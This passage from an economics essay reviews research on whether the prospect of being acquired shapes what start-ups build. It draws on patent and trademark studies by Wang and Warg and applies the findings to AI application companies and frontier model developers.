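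Letina and colleagues also find that a ban could be especially harmful to breakthroughs, which seems to contradict the findings of Cabral and of Callander and Matouschek. The models differ in what they assume founders know in advance. In Letina and colleagues' model, a start-up with a breakthrough takes the whole market and has no reason to sell, so sales reward only lesser discoveries. But start-ups don't know beforehand which kind of discovery they will make, so the hope of a sale encourages research that sometimes leads to a breakthrough. If the most expensive projects are the most likely to produce one, a ban would stop those projects first. In the other two models, founders choose how bold to be, and the prospect of a sale encourages them to be less bold.

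Which account fits better depends on the kind of work. Founders choosing what to build can tell that a new kind of program is bolder than an add-on for an existing one, but researchers testing ways to train a model often can't tell whether they will get a small improvement or a large one.

### What patents and trademarks show

Researchers have tested whether start-ups adapt to buyers by comparing start-ups' inventions with those of potential buyers. Wang's dissertation, *Competition, Entrepreneurship, and Innovation*, whose first chapter is called "Catering Innovation", matched start-up databases with patents and LinkedIn employment histories. The final sample included more than 1,900 entrepreneurs who launched companies between 1980 and 2010, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *It's a Startup — and Almost Certainly a Future Acquisition*.

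Wang measured the overlap between start-ups and their potential buyers by whether they held patents in the same technical classes and how often their patents cited each other. Overlap was greater where a few large firms dominated the pool of potential buyers. Large firms should value an invention more because they can use it in more products. To separate the effect of the buyers from founders' existing interests, Wang used what each founder had cited before starting the company, and corrected for the fact that only some inventors become founders.

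She estimates that the market for acquisitions accounts for 5% to 16% of entrepreneurs' innovation, with the strongest effects in information technology and biotechnology. These percentages measure how much inventions would change overall if that market had no influence, not the share of start-ups built for sale.

Start-ups facing more concentrated buyers also had more citations per patent, which Wang interprets as higher quality. This is hard to reconcile with her view that adapting to buyers leads to fewer breakthroughs. Some of the extra citations may reflect the field, because a patent close to the work of a large research department has more people who could cite it. The founders were also unusual, averaging more than eight patents each, compared with 1.4 for inventors in general and none for most software founders.

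Warg (2022), in *The Acquisition Option and Startup Innovations*, reaches more start-ups by using trademarks as well as patents. Of 33,435 American start-ups with venture capital, 22% had a patent and 55% had a trademark. A trademark filing lists the goods and services that a company sells, so it can show what a software or retail start-up does even if it has invented nothing patentable. Warg compared the words in each start-up's filings with those of listed companies, which stood in for potential buyers:

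similarity = words in common ÷ √(start-up's distinct words × buyer's distinct words)

If a start-up's filings contain 100 different words, a listed company's contain 400 and the two sets share 40, the similarity is 40/200, or 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. The average for new trademarks was about 21. For each start-up, Warg took the ten most similar listed companies and counted how many other start-ups similar to each of them had recently been bought.

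Start-ups moved towards areas with more purchases. A typical difference between a busy area and a quiet one, about four purchases a year in the trademark data, came with 2% to 4% more similarity in new patents and trademarks. That would raise a similarity score of 21.1 to between 21.5 and 21.9. Changes in a start-up's whole collection were smaller, at 0.5% to 1%.

Warg acknowledges that these results can't show that buyers attracted the start-ups, because growing customer demand would bring both more inventions and more acquisitions. Warg therefore looked for something that made being bought less important to start-ups without changing customer demand. From the 1990s, American states began, at different times, to let their pension funds invest in venture capital. Local start-ups could then raise money more easily and had less need for a buyer.

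After a state changed its rules, its start-ups' similarity to potential buyers fell by about 2% in trademarks and 4.5% in patents, relative to start-ups in the same industries elsewhere. Higher demand would not explain this fall. The trademark result was statistically weaker and disappeared with some comparison groups. Warg could not measure the effect in California and New York, home to a large share of American start-ups, because they changed their rules too early. More money may also have let founders try more unusual ideas, whether or not they cared about being bought. Even so, the rule changes provide better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of busy and quiet areas.

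Warg's explanation is that adapting to a buyer raises the price in a sale but makes the company worth less if it lists on a stock market. A rough estimate is that 25 of every 100 AI start-ups that raise money are sold and one lists. At those rates, an extra $2 million on the sale price is worth an average of $500,000 per start-up to founders and investors combined. A drop in the listing value would outweigh that gain only if it exceeded $50 million. Most start-ups therefore have good reason to consider closely what buyers want, but a company with a real chance of listing at several billion dollars could easily lose more than it gains by adapting to a buyer. Letina and colleagues find that making listings more profitable would encourage innovation, whereas taxing acquisitions would probably discourage it.

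The number of possible buyers matters too. Masclans finds that start-ups built on scientific research have up to 40% fewer potential buyers than other start-ups, and that those buyers are 53% larger on average. Large buyers can do more with an invention, but they can also keep most of the gain when the start-up has no good alternative. This disadvantage shrinks when a start-up can bring its product to market itself. Having fewer buyers should make founders who hope to sell wary of science-based projects, but this is evidence about the rewards, not about what founders chose to build.

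### Other reasons to build near a large firm

Large technology firms may buy start-ups in response to trends in invention rather than start those trends, according to Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe's *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (2025). Across the 1,200 purchases they studied, inventive activity usually rose before a purchase and stayed high afterwards only where further purchases followed. Founders might also have kept working in those fields because they expected more purchases, so the pattern does not rule out that start-ups change what they build to attract buyers. But it shows why many sales in a busy field are weak evidence that they do. Most of the start-ups in the study held no patents.

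Other founders can also learn about customers from a purchase. When a large firm pays $300 million for a start-up that checks freight invoices, people who knew nothing about freight learn that the market may be worth entering. Jin, Leccese and Wagman (2024) call this a signalling effect. It could draw in founders who don't intend to sell, and they would then look just like founders who hoped to be bought next.

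Customer demand explains a lot of what looks like start-ups adapting to potential buyers. Teh and Wang give several examples of start-ups that make themselves more attractive to a buyer by fitting in with its products, such as chip companies that design for Nvidia's systems and security companies that build for Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. But a security company that ignored those two clouds would give up most of its customers, so it would have to support them even if the law stopped Amazon and Microsoft from buying companies.

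Cheap testing has a similar effect. Waybill can find out within weeks whether an add-on sells, because the shipping program already has customers, while a complete rival program would take years to build. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found that after Amazon began renting out servers, investors moved towards ideas they could test cheaply, a shift that had nothing to do with buyers. Fashion can also make start-ups alike, because if investors all want coding agents one year, founders who need money will build them.

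These motives are hard to separate using founders' and investors' own accounts. A founder raising money has reason to describe a large independent company, while one looking for a buyer has reason to stress how well the product fits with the buyer's. Venture capitalists who complain about a kill zone may be describing a real fear, or explaining why they turned a start-up down. Such accounts can suggest motives to test, but the patents and trademarks are better evidence of what people did.

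A good test needs a change that affects some acquirers but not customers. The European Union's new merger guidelines may provide one if they keep the draft's rule that gatekeepers such as Google and Microsoft can't use the innovation shield. If the prospect of being bought affects what start-ups build, European start-ups should then shift from products that suit the gatekeepers towards products that suit other acquirers. Demand, fashion and the cost of testing would not obviously produce that shift, although the EU's other rules for gatekeepers might.

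### Applications and frontier models

The companies Wang studied were founded by 2010, and Warg's study appeared in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so neither study measures how today's AI founders behave. The economic models still suggest that the hope of being bought affects companies that use AI models differently from companies that train them.

A company like Waybill has many possible buyers but can't predict which one will make an offer, so designing the product for one buyer is risky. Suppose one design is worth $60 million to one shipping-software company and $20 million to any other buyer, while another is worth $45 million to each of five companies. If buyers bid against each other and Waybill has no better alternative, the first design sells for a little over $20 million and the second for about $45 million. Founders of application companies should therefore design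 for a type of buyer, for example by connecting to all the common shipping programs, which their customers also want.

SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, shows how hard it can be to foresee who will buy a start-up. SpaceX had no AI developer of its own when Anysphere started, so the founders can't have designed their first product with SpaceX in mind. They might still have designed it to attract some large technology firm, but programmers' willingness to pay for the product is enough to explain why they built it.

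A company that trains frontier models has far fewer possible buyers, and most of them have competing models, so its product is closest to the rival program in the first example. An incumbent might pay a lot to remove such a competitor, but this is the kind of purchase that authorities are most likely to examine. The likely scrutiny lowers the expected price of an ordinary sale and makes the team a larger part of what the company can offer. Founders who expected a deal like Inflection's would gain little from fitting their product to Microsoft's, and more from training a model that proved their skill.

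The largest model companies also have the least need to please a buyer. In Warg's account, start-ups adapt less to potential buyers when they can easily raise money, and a company that can raise as much as Anthropic can plan for a stock-market listing. A smaller developer that can't raise its next round has to consider what Google or Nvidia would pay for, even if its founders didn't initially plan to sell.
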